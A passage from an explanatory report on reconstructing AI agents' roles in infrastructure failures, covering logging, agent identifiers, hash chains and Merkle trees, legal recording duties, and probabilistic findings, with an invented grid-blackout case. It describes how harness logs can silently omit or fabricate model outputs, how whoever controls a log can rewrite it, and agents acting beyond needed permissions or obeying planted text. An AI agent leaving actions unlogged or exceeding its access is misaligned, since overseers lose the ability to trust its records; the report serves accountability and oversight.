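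The OECD's common reporting framework may have the widest reach, because the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning it into a standard, which they aim to publish in October 2027. Garris explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the working draft expands the OECD's 29 data elements to 36, and that the largest group describes the harm. The draft covers any harmful or potentially harmful event "associated with" an AI system, so a report that follows it will not by itself establish that the system was a cause. The standard will leave it to others to decide which incidents to report, who must report them and to whom.

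## Records that must exist before the failure

The sample entry for Amazon's December outage is missing the model version and the number of similar tasks Kiro had completed safely. An investigator can fill in such blanks only if somebody recorded the answers before the failure. When engineers install an AI system, they therefore have to decide what it will log without knowing which failure investigators will use the logs to explain.

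### Seven questions and their records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it specifies a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. A utility that says "a person approves every breaker command" should be able to name the log of approvals, the log of commands, and who writes each. The table below starts from the questions investigators ask after a failure.

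| Question | Record needed | Who holds it | Keep for at least | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | An identifier for each running agent, linked to an account and a responsible person | Deployer, developer | 1 year | Any way to get past a shared login or a model name |
| Which model and settings? | Exact version, standing instructions, temperature, available tools | Developer, deployer | 1 year after last use | A meaningful replay |
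| What did it read? | Prompts, sensor readings, documents and web pages as they were at the time | Deployer | 6 months | The means to tell bad data or a planted order from model error |
| What did it do? | Each tool call, and the receiving system's own log of it | Deployer, infrastructure operator | 1 year | Proof that a command arrived and took effect |
| What was it allowed to do? | Permissions, changes to them, and approvals of specific commands | Deployer | 1 year after they end | The means to separate the agent's part from that of whoever gave it access |
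| Did a person step in? | Who overrode the system, when, and what they could see | Infrastructure operator, deployer | 1 year | The difference between the agent's actions and a person's corrections |
| Where did the code come from? | Author, AI tools used, reviewers, tests | Whoever maintains the software | 1 year after the code is retired | Any sign that AI wrote the faulty part |

These periods are suggestions based on how long earlier causes went unnoticed, and no law sets them. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, Microsoft's July defect caused an outage in November, and Knight Capital's losses in 2012 involved code it had moved in 2005. The text an agent reads gets a shorter period because it takes up the most space and contains the most personal data.

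### What an agent's log should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, is the most detailed proposal for such records. It divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how people trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it received. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

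Investigators need different records to test for each group. Suppose a coding agent misses a bug because its harness, the program that passes text between the model and its tools, cut off the error messages. If the log contains only what the model wrote, the missed bug will look like the model's fault. Ezell and colleagues therefore want a log of every component's inputs and outputs, including those of the harness and any filters.

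Under the proposal, an incident report should give the exact model and system version, the settings, the tools, and a redacted log. The developer and deployer should also keep the complete log, a record of how the agent got access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after its use, in case investigators ask for them. The tool's state matters because the same command can have different effects depending on it. An order to cut a power plant's output by a tenth removes 100 megawatts if the plant is producing 1,000, but 20 if it is producing 200.

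In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers zero retention, under which they stored nothing by default. A bank or utility has good reasons to want such an agreement, but it should then store the transcripts itself, because nobody else will have them. Those transcripts may still be incomplete, since some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

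Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period for records, which companies can extend when something goes wrong, and a longer period for agents with riskier tasks or tools. An extension helps only if somebody notices the problem before the records are deleted, so infrastructure agents should get the longer period from the start.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents from the same release share a version tag. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls this tag a partial identifier because it narrows the search without singling out one agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent identifiers that distinguish individual agents, even otherwise identical ones. An agent may also start helper agents, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers that link them to the original agent.

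Existing credentials only partly identify the agent behind an action. A login token or access key points to an account, but if a utility runs 40 agents through one maintenance account, the substation's log cannot show which of them opened the breaker. A network address is even less reliable. The identifier also has to lead to someone accountable for the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term "thin" identity for the connection between an AI's actions and the people most able to control them.

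Attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users, and a stolen identifier can make an innocent company look responsible. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to tell whether identifier schemes would work at scale. In September 2026 the IETF, which develops internet standards, was still drafting its own scheme.

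*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that has no identifier. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference number, into text the agent will read. The company hosting the model then searches its logs for that string within a narrow time window. The paper reports near-perfect detection when the agent's operator is not trying to hide.

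An operator trying to hide could use software to reword everything before the model sees it. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues build the signal from details the agent needs for its task, so that removing them also makes the agent less useful. The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

Infrastructure operators could have their control systems return a unique reference number with every reply. An agent that read the reply would normally pass the number to its model, which would put it in the developer's log. After a failure, the developer could search for the number from the disputed command, as long as it still had the log.

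### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets investigators detect whether an agent or a person has edited it. The simplest kind is a hash chain, which calculates each entry's hash from its own text and the previous entry's hash. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents, uses essentially this formula:

hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, text of entry *i*)

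H is the function that computes a hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 names breaker 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:01 Agent reads temperature of line 12 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 14:00:02 Agent orders breaker 12 to open | 7c09 | 19b8 |
| 3 | 14:00:04 Agent reports task complete | e2d3 | 50fa |

If somebody changes "breaker 12" to "breaker 21" in entry 2, the text no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash with 19b8 makes entry 3 fail the check, because entry 3's hash depended on the original hash, 7c09. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, and the altered chain will look consistent.

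The log therefore needs an outside witness, such as a regulator or a commercial timestamping service, that regularly receives and stores the latest hash. If the witness holds e2d3 but the log's chain ends in 50fa, someone must have rewritten the log. This doesn't protect entries made since the last hash was sent. OpenAI's agents acted every eleven seconds on their busiest day. At that rate, sending one hash a minute leaves five or six actions unprotected.

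To check one entry against the witness's hash, an investigator needs the text of every later entry too. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the three entries above:

1. Hash each entry separately to get A, B and C.
2. Hash A and B together to get D.
3. Hash D and C together to get the root, and send the root to the witness.

To prove that entry 2 was in the log, the company shows the investigator the entry's text along with A and C. The investigator calculates B from the text, D from A and B, and the root from D and C, then compares that root with the witness's copy. The company does not have to reveal entry 1 or entry 3.

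The proofs stay small even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. It also describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses Merkle trees to record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. That system also has a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer version of a log still contains everything in the older one.

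### When a sealed log is false

These methods can show that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded every action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree and an outside witness, explicitly excludes completeness, meaning a record of every action, from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for actions that pass through Mandato's own checks.

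In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal that an agent's harness had recorded the model's output inaccurately. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record.

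A record can also be incomplete without anyone falsifying it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected it and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Reading such records more carefully does not reliably reveal whether they have been altered. Three AI models identified between 49 and 85 percent of the records that Dai and colleagues had altered, but the model that identified the most also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37 percent of altered records.

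A second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's record. This exposed omissions, which appeared only in the researchers' log, and fabrications, which appeared only in the harness's record. In one test, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These runs were coding tasks of seven minutes at most, so the method might do worse with hundreds of agents in a control centre.

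Zhao gives a general argument for the second record. Suppose an agent sends two approved commands and logs both. If it also sent a third command without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be the same. So no method that uses only that log can distinguish the two cases, even if a hash chain protects it.

Investigators need better records to clear an AI agent than to implicate it. If a substation's log contains even one command that is missing from a complete log of approvals, the claim that a person approved every command is false. To support that claim, investigators need an independent record that would have included every command the agent could have sent.

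The agent's side should log each command when it is sent, and the substation, router or exchange should log it on arrival. A shared reference number lets investigators match the two entries. The receiving system should also record which program sent the command. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway's log shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and investigators can't tell which from the gateway's log.

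Approvals need the same independence. A click on "yes" in the agent's own window is weaker evidence than a permission that comes from a separate system and specifies the breaker, the action and the time allowed. The IETF draft that Zhao examines requires a log of the action an agent requested but not of details such as the recipient, so a log that meets only that requirement might include "open breaker" without identifying the breaker.

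For human overrides, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists evidence of oversight that includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, and the conditions under which the reviewer should intervene. These records cannot show what the reviewer understood.

### Where the code and the model came from

If a failure follows a software change, investigators have to trace the program on the failed device back to whoever or whatever wrote it. A build service turns source code into the program that machines run. In a signed build, it also issues a signed statement containing the source version and the hash of the finished program. Investigators can hash the program on the device and look for the matching statement.

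A company's signature on the program is not enough by itself. In the attack on SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result as usual. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) therefore grades how far others can trust the build statement. At level 1 a statement exists, and at level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so a developer's scripts can't forge a statement.

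These levels do not show whether a person or an AI system wrote the source code. AI-written code is usually marked with a line in the description of the change. Anthropic's Claude Code adds this line by default, and the Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the AI tool and model version they used. But anyone can delete the line, and code that an engineer copies from a chat window never gets one, so a missing line is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

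The coding tool's own log is better evidence, because investigators can compare its suggestions with the final code. That code is often a mixture, as when an agent writes a function and an engineer changes two lines, so the log should cover individual changes and show who accepted each one. The record should also include engineers' questions to AI assistants. In one of the Amazon retail incidents, an engineer reportedly acted on an agent's bad advice, which a mark on AI-written code would not have shown.

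Model versions are harder to trace from outside. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but did not change the model's name. OpenAI was unsure of the cause, and suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined badly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore asks developers to keep a change log for each version that covers the training data, the training methods and the harness. Deployers should request a dated version instead of a general name, and log the version the developer reports with each answer.

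Developers also have to keep the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 2 bytes each is 2 terabytes, which costs little to store. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. But investigators also need the software that ran the model at the time, and permission to run the model. OpenAI still had the main model from the Hugging Face attack, but the outside researchers could not use it.

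### Recording duties that already exist

Aviation shows why the choice of what to record matters. The flight data recorder on USAir flight 427 did not record the position of the rudder or its pedals. Investigators had to infer both, which left room for a long dispute between Boeing and the pilots' union. US airliners built since August 2002 must record 88 kinds of data, including the pilots' control inputs and the resulting positions of the control surfaces, which is the same principle as logging a command at both ends.

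| Duty | What it covers | How long | What it leaves out for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flight data recorders | 88 measurements, including whether the autopilot is on | Latest 25 hours | Why software issued a command |
| NERC's PRC-002 grid standard | Breaker positions, voltage, current, frequency | 10 days | Who or what sent the command |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Orders, the algorithm responsible, changes to its software | 5 years | Prompts and reasoning |
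| US car event recorders | Speed, braking and similar data | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 under a 2024 rule | What the driving software detected |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least 6 months | A list of required fields for infrastructure |

The trading rules come closest to what an AI investigation needs. Firms must give each algorithm a unique identifier and record who made and who approved every material change to its software. But an outside developer could update a model the software uses without the firm changing its own software, so the identifier should also cover the model version.

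The grid standard has a different strength. It applies to the equipment, so a recorder captures a breaker opening whether a person, a script or an AI agent ordered it. But ten days is short, and investigators who first suspect an agent a month later will depend on whatever the utility happened to save.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. It lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For a system that protects a power grid, the Act gives the purposes of logging but doesn't specify what to record. Two technical standards on logging could supply those details, but Zhao notes that neither was final in September 2026.

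Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers the duty of providers to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page covers the same duty for deployers. Both groups must keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer whose supplier stores all the logs may therefore have none to keep. Financial institutions keep these logs under the rules of their own sector.

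None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a grid monitor in November 2027 might never have to log anything under the Act if the monitor's design doesn't change significantly.

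### AI systems outside the high-risk class

Even after the delay ends, many AI systems that can disrupt infrastructure may never count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for high-risk status: the provider must intend the system as a safety component, the system must serve certain kinds of infrastructure, and the deployer must be an officially designated critical entity. These conditions depend partly on where the system is used and who deploys it, so the same system can be high-risk at one company and unregulated at another.

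The draft classifies a system that looks for anomalies in grid stability as high-risk. It excludes systems for network optimisation and cybersecurity monitoring, as well as those that forecast electricity demand if other systems handle the core safety functions. But a demand forecast that is far too low can leave a grid short of power plants.

An agent that repairs network faults would probably not count as high-risk either, because under the 2026 regulation, systems intended solely for automation or performance do not have a safety function. The same is probably true of most coding agents. Trading agents are not on the high-risk list at all, although the trading rules cover their orders.

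The law could arguably be read more broadly. Its definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe an agent with access to circuit breakers. But the high-risk list covers only systems *intended* as safety components, and a provider can describe its product as a maintenance assistant. The Commission consulted on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026, and its website still labelled them a draft after the regulation took effect.

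Lawmakers could close much of this gap by applying the logging duty to the infrastructure instead of to a class of AI system. Any program that can send a command to a breaker, a core router or an exchange would have to identify itself, and the receiving equipment would log the identifier with the command. This would extend the grid standard's approach. The duty would not cover forecasts or code, which reach the equipment only through other software, so those would still need input logs and provenance records.

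McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure operators can write the high-risk requirements into their purchasing documents, so they don't have to wait for a new law. A large grid company has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small water utility buying a standard product may not.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing the text is cheap. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each reads and writes 2 million tokens a day at about 4 bytes a token:

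1,000 × 2,000,000 × 4 bytes = 8 gigabytes a day, or about 2.9 terabytes a year

At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, storing a year's text would cost about $73 a month if each piece is saved only once. Agents often send their whole transcript back to the model at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each produces 100,000 tokens of new text, but a log that saves the full transcript every time would contain about 5 million. Engineers can avoid this duplication by storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash.

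Tool data can cost far more to store than text. If each of the 1,000 agents works through a screen and saves a 200-kilobyte image of it every ten seconds, the images take up about 1.7 terabytes a day, more than 200 times as much as the text. Six months of images would cost nearly $8,000 a month to store at the same price. A company could keep all the text for a year and the images for a few weeks, or longer for agents that can send commands to equipment.

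Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. Prompts may contain customers' names, medical details and passwords, so a store of complete transcripts is a target for thieves. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the company disclose entries individually. *Mandato* can replace a sensitive value with its hash, and anyone who still has the original value can later prove that the agent used it. A plain hash of a phone number gives little protection, because a thief can hash every possible number and look for a match, so the system has to mix in a secret random value before hashing.

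These techniques also help protect trade secrets, since a company can prove that one command was in its log without revealing the rest. Ezell and colleagues suggest providing access to the harness or the model's internals at the developer's premises.

They also point out that uncertainty about liability may discourage companies from documenting incidents. A detailed log can help the other side in court, so a company's lawyers may recommend the shortest retention period the law allows. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, give companies a reason to keep records. If an injured person sues and the maker of a product fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The rules cover software, including AI systems, but only individuals can claim under them,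 so a bank or factory that loses money in a blackout cannot.

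## Writing the finding, with a worked case

Even with good records, investigators are rarely certain of every step between an AI agent's command and a failure, so they have to state in their finding how sure they are of each conclusion. Accident boards, intelligence agencies, civil courts and forensic scientists have each worked out ways to do this.

### How other fields express certainty

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sums up an accident investigation in a statement of probable cause. In March 2024, a Ford in its hands-free driving mode, BlueCruise, hit stationary cars on a Philadelphia highway, killing two people. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Ford driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It named two contributing causes: the driver was going about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford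 had poorly integrated its speed management with BlueCruise, which allowed the speeding.

This form suits the summary of an AI finding because it can include the person, the automation and the manufacturer. But the board wrote that the distraction was "likely" from phone use and gave no scale for that word, so readers have to guess how sure the board was.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened or been as serious, where "probably" means at least 66 percent. Investigators test separately whether the factor existed and whether it had an influence. A factor that fails the influence test can still appear in the report as an "other factor that increased risk". That label covers both factors that probably made no difference and factors for which there is too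 little evidence to tell, so investigators who apply it to an AI system should specify which they mean.

US intelligence analysts also have a scale, in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The same words have different meanings in the two scales.

| Term | ICD 203 | ATSB |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99% or more |
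| Very likely | 80–95% | 90% or more |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66% or more |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10% or less |

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They would write "The agent very likely made the change. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." According to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies use them inconsistently. Investigators should therefore explain the basis for their confidence.

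Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court illustrates the difference with a jar of 100 marbles, some black and some white. If you draw 20 and 13 are black, the jar probably holds more black marbles than white. If you draw 70 and 40 are black, a smaller share of the marbles drawn is black, but you have a firmer basis for the same conclusion.

English civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely to be true than not. Leggatt (2023) argues in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* that the evidence must also be adequate. If a blue bus hits someone and one company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in town, that figure alone does not prove that its bus was involved. Likewise, if AI agents send 80 percent of the commands on a control network, an investigator still needs evidence about the command that caused the failure.

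Courts have also had to rule on explanations that were accepted only because the alternatives seemed less likely. After a fire at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes, a judge was left with two possible causes, an electrician's cigarette end and a spark from a disused live cable. The judge thought the cable much less likely and ruled that this made the cigarette the probable cause in law. Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, held that no such rule exists, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result only because the evidence as a whole supported it. In an earlier case, the House of Lords overturned a finding that a submarine had sunk a ship in calm seas. The trial judge had thought this extremely improbable but accepted it after rejecting the rival theory, and should instead have found the cause unproven. An inquiry can make the same mistake if it blames an AI agent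 only because it has excluded operators, scripts and intruders.

Forensic scientists avoid giving the probability that a suspect did something. They report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the agent did it) / P(evidence if it did not)

A ratio of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as probable if the agent did it as if it did not. Concluding that the agent is ten times as likely to have done it as not is a mistake, which the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, calls the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. The guidance also discourages phrases such as "consistent with" when an expert has only one explanation to assess, because the same evidence may be consistent with others.

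| Part of an AI finding | Most suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Which system made a change | Likelihood ratios, combined with a stated starting probability |
| Whether the change made a difference | A defined probability word, with confidence given separately |
| Summary of all the causes | Probable cause and contributing causes |
| Whether somebody must pay damages | Balance of probabilities, which a court applies |

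### An invented blackout

The following case is invented, including its companies and figures. At 18:40:12 on 9 October, the voltage set-points at twelve substations run by Eastmoor Grid rose by 3 percent. Less than four minutes later, generators began to disconnect because of high voltage, and by 18:46 two million customers had no power. A contractor, Calder Maintenance, was using an AI agent to check settings on Eastmoor's control server. The agent needed only to read the set-points, but its account could also change them.

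The investigators list four explanations for the change:

- a control-room operator entered it
- an engineer's script loaded an old configuration
- an intruder made it with stolen credentials
- the AI agent made it.

Whether the change caused the blackout is a separate question, because a device that lowers voltage was out of service that evening and two power plants were giving less voltage support than their contracts required.

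Before they look at the evidence from that evening, the investigators need a starting probability. Eastmoor recorded 200 unplanned set-point changes in the previous year and traced ten to the agent. That gives 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The investigators then use samples of earlier activity to estimate how often each piece of evidence would appear if the agent made the change, and how often it would appear if the agent did not.

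| Evidence | If the agent made the change | If it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control server's log lists the commands under the agent's account | 90% | 9% | 10 |
| A separate network recorder shows traffic from the agent's machine to the server at that moment | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| The developer's log contains the twelve new values within a minute of the change | 80% | 4% | 20 |

None of the percentages is 0 or 100. Engineers sometimes borrow the agent's account, and the agent often connects to the server for routine checks. The developer's clock may be a minute off, so the agent might only have read and repeated values that someone else had just entered.

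The investigators also check the agent's machine for an intruder or another user, because anyone controlling it could have produced the first two records together. They find nobody, and treat the records as independent. They can then multiply the starting odds by the ratios:

1/19 × 10 × 6 = 60/19, or about 3.16 to 1

The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 3.16 to 1 give 3.16 / 4.16, or about 76 percent. The developer's log raises the odds by another factor of 20, to about 63 to 1, or about 98 percent.

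Eastmoor's engineers simulate the evening 1,000 times with the change and 1,000 times without it. The grid collapses in 900 runs with the change and in 270 without it, so the probability that the change was necessary for the collapse is 1 − 270/900, or 0.7. The probability that the agent made the change and that the blackout would not have happened without it is therefore 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69 percent.

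Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the grid would have failed without the change. There is about a 30 percent chance that the agent made the change but the blackout would have happened anyway, and less than a 2 percent chance that something or someone else made it. Even perfect logs could not raise the probability of the full claim above 70 percent, so the investigators should spend their remaining time on the simulator.

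### When the evidence is weaker

Suppose the developer deleted its log after 30 days, as it does for every customer. The probability that the agent made the change stays at 76 percent, and the full claim falls to 53 percent. If the developer instead has the log and finds no match, the probability that the agent made the change falls from 76 percent to 40 percent. This is because a search would find no match 20 percent of the time if the agent made the change and 96 percent of the time if it did not, a ratio of about 0.21. The finding therefore has to make clear whether a record was unavailable or somebody searched it and found nothing.

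Two records may also come from the same source. If the supposedly separate network recorder only copied entries from the control server's log, its ratio is 1 instead of 6, because a copy adds no new evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator warns against this double-counting.

Someone could also object to the starting probability. The agent had never changed more than one substation at a time, so a sceptical investigator might start at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99.

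| Assumptions | Agent made the change, without the developer's log | Agent made the change, with it | Full causal claim, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the case above | 76% | 98% | 69% |
| Two records share a source | 34% | 91% | 64% |
| Starting probability of 1% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| Both problems | 9% | 67% | 47% |

The developer's log matters most when the other evidence is poor. When both problems are present, the probability that the agent made the change is 9 percent without the log and 67 percent with it, though the full causal claim still falls short of the civil standard of proof.

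### False precision

Many lawyers would object to this arithmetic. In the recycling-centre case, Toulson called it "illusory" to express the probability of a past event as a percentage, because the event either happened or did not, and warned of "pseudo-mathematics". Leggatt replies with the example of two coins that have landed out of sight. He says it makes sense to put the chance that both are heads at 25 percent, because the figure describes what the evidence supports. But he agrees that courts seldom have a rational basis for such numbers, and prefers judges to avoid them.

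Intelligence analysts have a similar complaint. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of assessments writes that analysts have to "split hairs" to use the official scale, and that only a tiny percentage of those assessments used it.

The objection is right about the figures in the invented case. Nobody could justify choosing 98 percent over 97, and the 0.7 depends on how the simulator treats small solar installations. If other reasonable settings give values from 0.55 to 0.85, the full claim could be anywhere from 54 to 84 percent, before accounting for any doubt about the logs.

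However, avoiding numbers can also hide a mistake in the reasoning. Leggatt describes a case in which a baby's oxygen supply might have been turned off. For illustration, the judge put the chance that it was turned off at 55 percent and, if it was, the chance that a nurse did it by accident at 60 percent. Each step passes the civil test, but the chance that both are true is only 33 percent. The blackout inquiry could make the same mistake. Without the developer's log, it would conclude that the agent "likely" made the change. If the change was 60 percent likely to have been necessary, that would be "likely" too, yet the full claim would be only 46 percent likely.

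Numbers also let a critic change an input and see whether the conclusion still holds. Readers cannot check a figure like the homeland security secretary's "98 percent confident" in November 2026 unless it comes with the inputs and reasoning behind it.

A sensible compromise is to publish the calculation in an appendix and use words with defined meanings in the finding. The Forensic Science Regulator lets experts report a ratio to two significant figures only if they have good data. With limited data, they give a range, such as "between ten and one hundred", and a verbal equivalent. If they have only their experience, they use words alone, and nobody may convert the words back into a number.

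### How the finding should read

The two starting probabilities put the agent's role at 92 or 98 percent, on either side of ICD 203's boundary between "very likely" and "almost certain", so the investigators choose the weaker term. Their finding could read:

> In this finding, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.
>
> 1. An AI agent very likely raised the voltage set-points at twelve substations at 18:40:12 on 9 October. The control server, a separate network recorder and the developer's log support this.
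> 2. Calder Maintenance ran the agent under a contract with Eastmoor Grid. The panel has high confidence in this, because the account records of Calder and the developer match.
> 3. The agent's action was likely a but-for cause of the blackout. The panel has moderate confidence in this, because the simulations depend on the behaviour of small solar installations that nobody measured.
> 4. A voltage-lowering device was out of service, and two power plants gave less support than their contracts required. Both contributed to the blackout. Calder also gave the agent permission to change set-points, which its task did not require, and Eastmoor did not require a person to approve such changes.
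> 5. The panel does not know why the agent made the change. Calder had deleted the agent's instructions and the documents it read.
> 6. The panel would reconsider item 1 if evidence emerged that another user controlled the agent's machine, or that the agent received the new values only after the change. It would reconsider item 3 if data from solar installations showed that the voltage was already out of control before 18:40.

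The finding does not blame the model, because item 5 leaves open whether the agent misread a setting, followed a careless instruction or obeyed planted text. The finding should also lead to a recommendation that contractors keep these records. After the BlueCruise crash and a similar one in Texas, NTSB (2026) called for rules on recording crash data because no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record it.

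Item 4 does not describe Calder's permissions as a cause of the blackout. Suppose narrower permissions would have had only a 70 percent chance of preventing the change, because the agent might have found another account to use. The chance that they would have prevented the blackout is then 0.7 × 0.69, or about 48 percent. A court would probably not hold that the permissions caused the blackout.

The ATSB could still list the permissions as a contributing factor. Its paper *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that the bureau asks whether each factor probably affected the next link in the chain, rather than the accident itself. This helps investigators find more problems to correct, but the connection to the accident weakens with each link. A reader who wants to know whether the permissions caused the blackout also needs the 48 percent figure.

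### Interim statements, dissent and reopening

The public will not wait a year for a finding like this, so an early statement can report established facts and leave the cause open. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and a 76-year-old woman died. According to her family, the driver told police he had engaged Autopilot. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding, based on the car's data, that the driver had engaged the self-driving system and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

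These facts corrected a misleading impression within weeks, but did not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. In the invented blackout, an interim statement could give the time of the set-point change and disclose that an AI agent had access. It should also name the other explanations still under investigation, or many readers will take the mention of the agent as an accusation.

Investigators who still disagree should publish the disagreement. Members of the NTSB's board can attach dissenting statements to a report, and ODNI requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences. A dissent is most useful when it identifies the step in dispute. If one member of the blackout panel starts from 1 percent instead of 5, the wording of the finding need not change. If another puts the probability of necessity at 0.45, the full claim falls to 44 percent, and that member should reject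 item 3.

A finding can also turn out to be wrong. The NTSB "never officially closes an investigation", according to rules that JD Supra quotes. Parties and others with a direct interest can ask it to change a probable cause if they have new evidence or can show that the findings are wrong. FindLaw's *Petitions for reconsideration or modification of report* gives the other parties 90 days to comment and bars petitioners from simply repeating old arguments.

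The board used this process to change its findings on a Cessna Citation that crashed in Indiana in November 2018. It had first blamed an automatic device on the left wing for a roll that the pilot could not recover from. After the device's maker petitioned, the board concluded that it could not determine why the roll began. An AI developer should have the same right to challenge a finding. Blackout victims should also have it if an inquiry clears the agent and the missing logs are later found.
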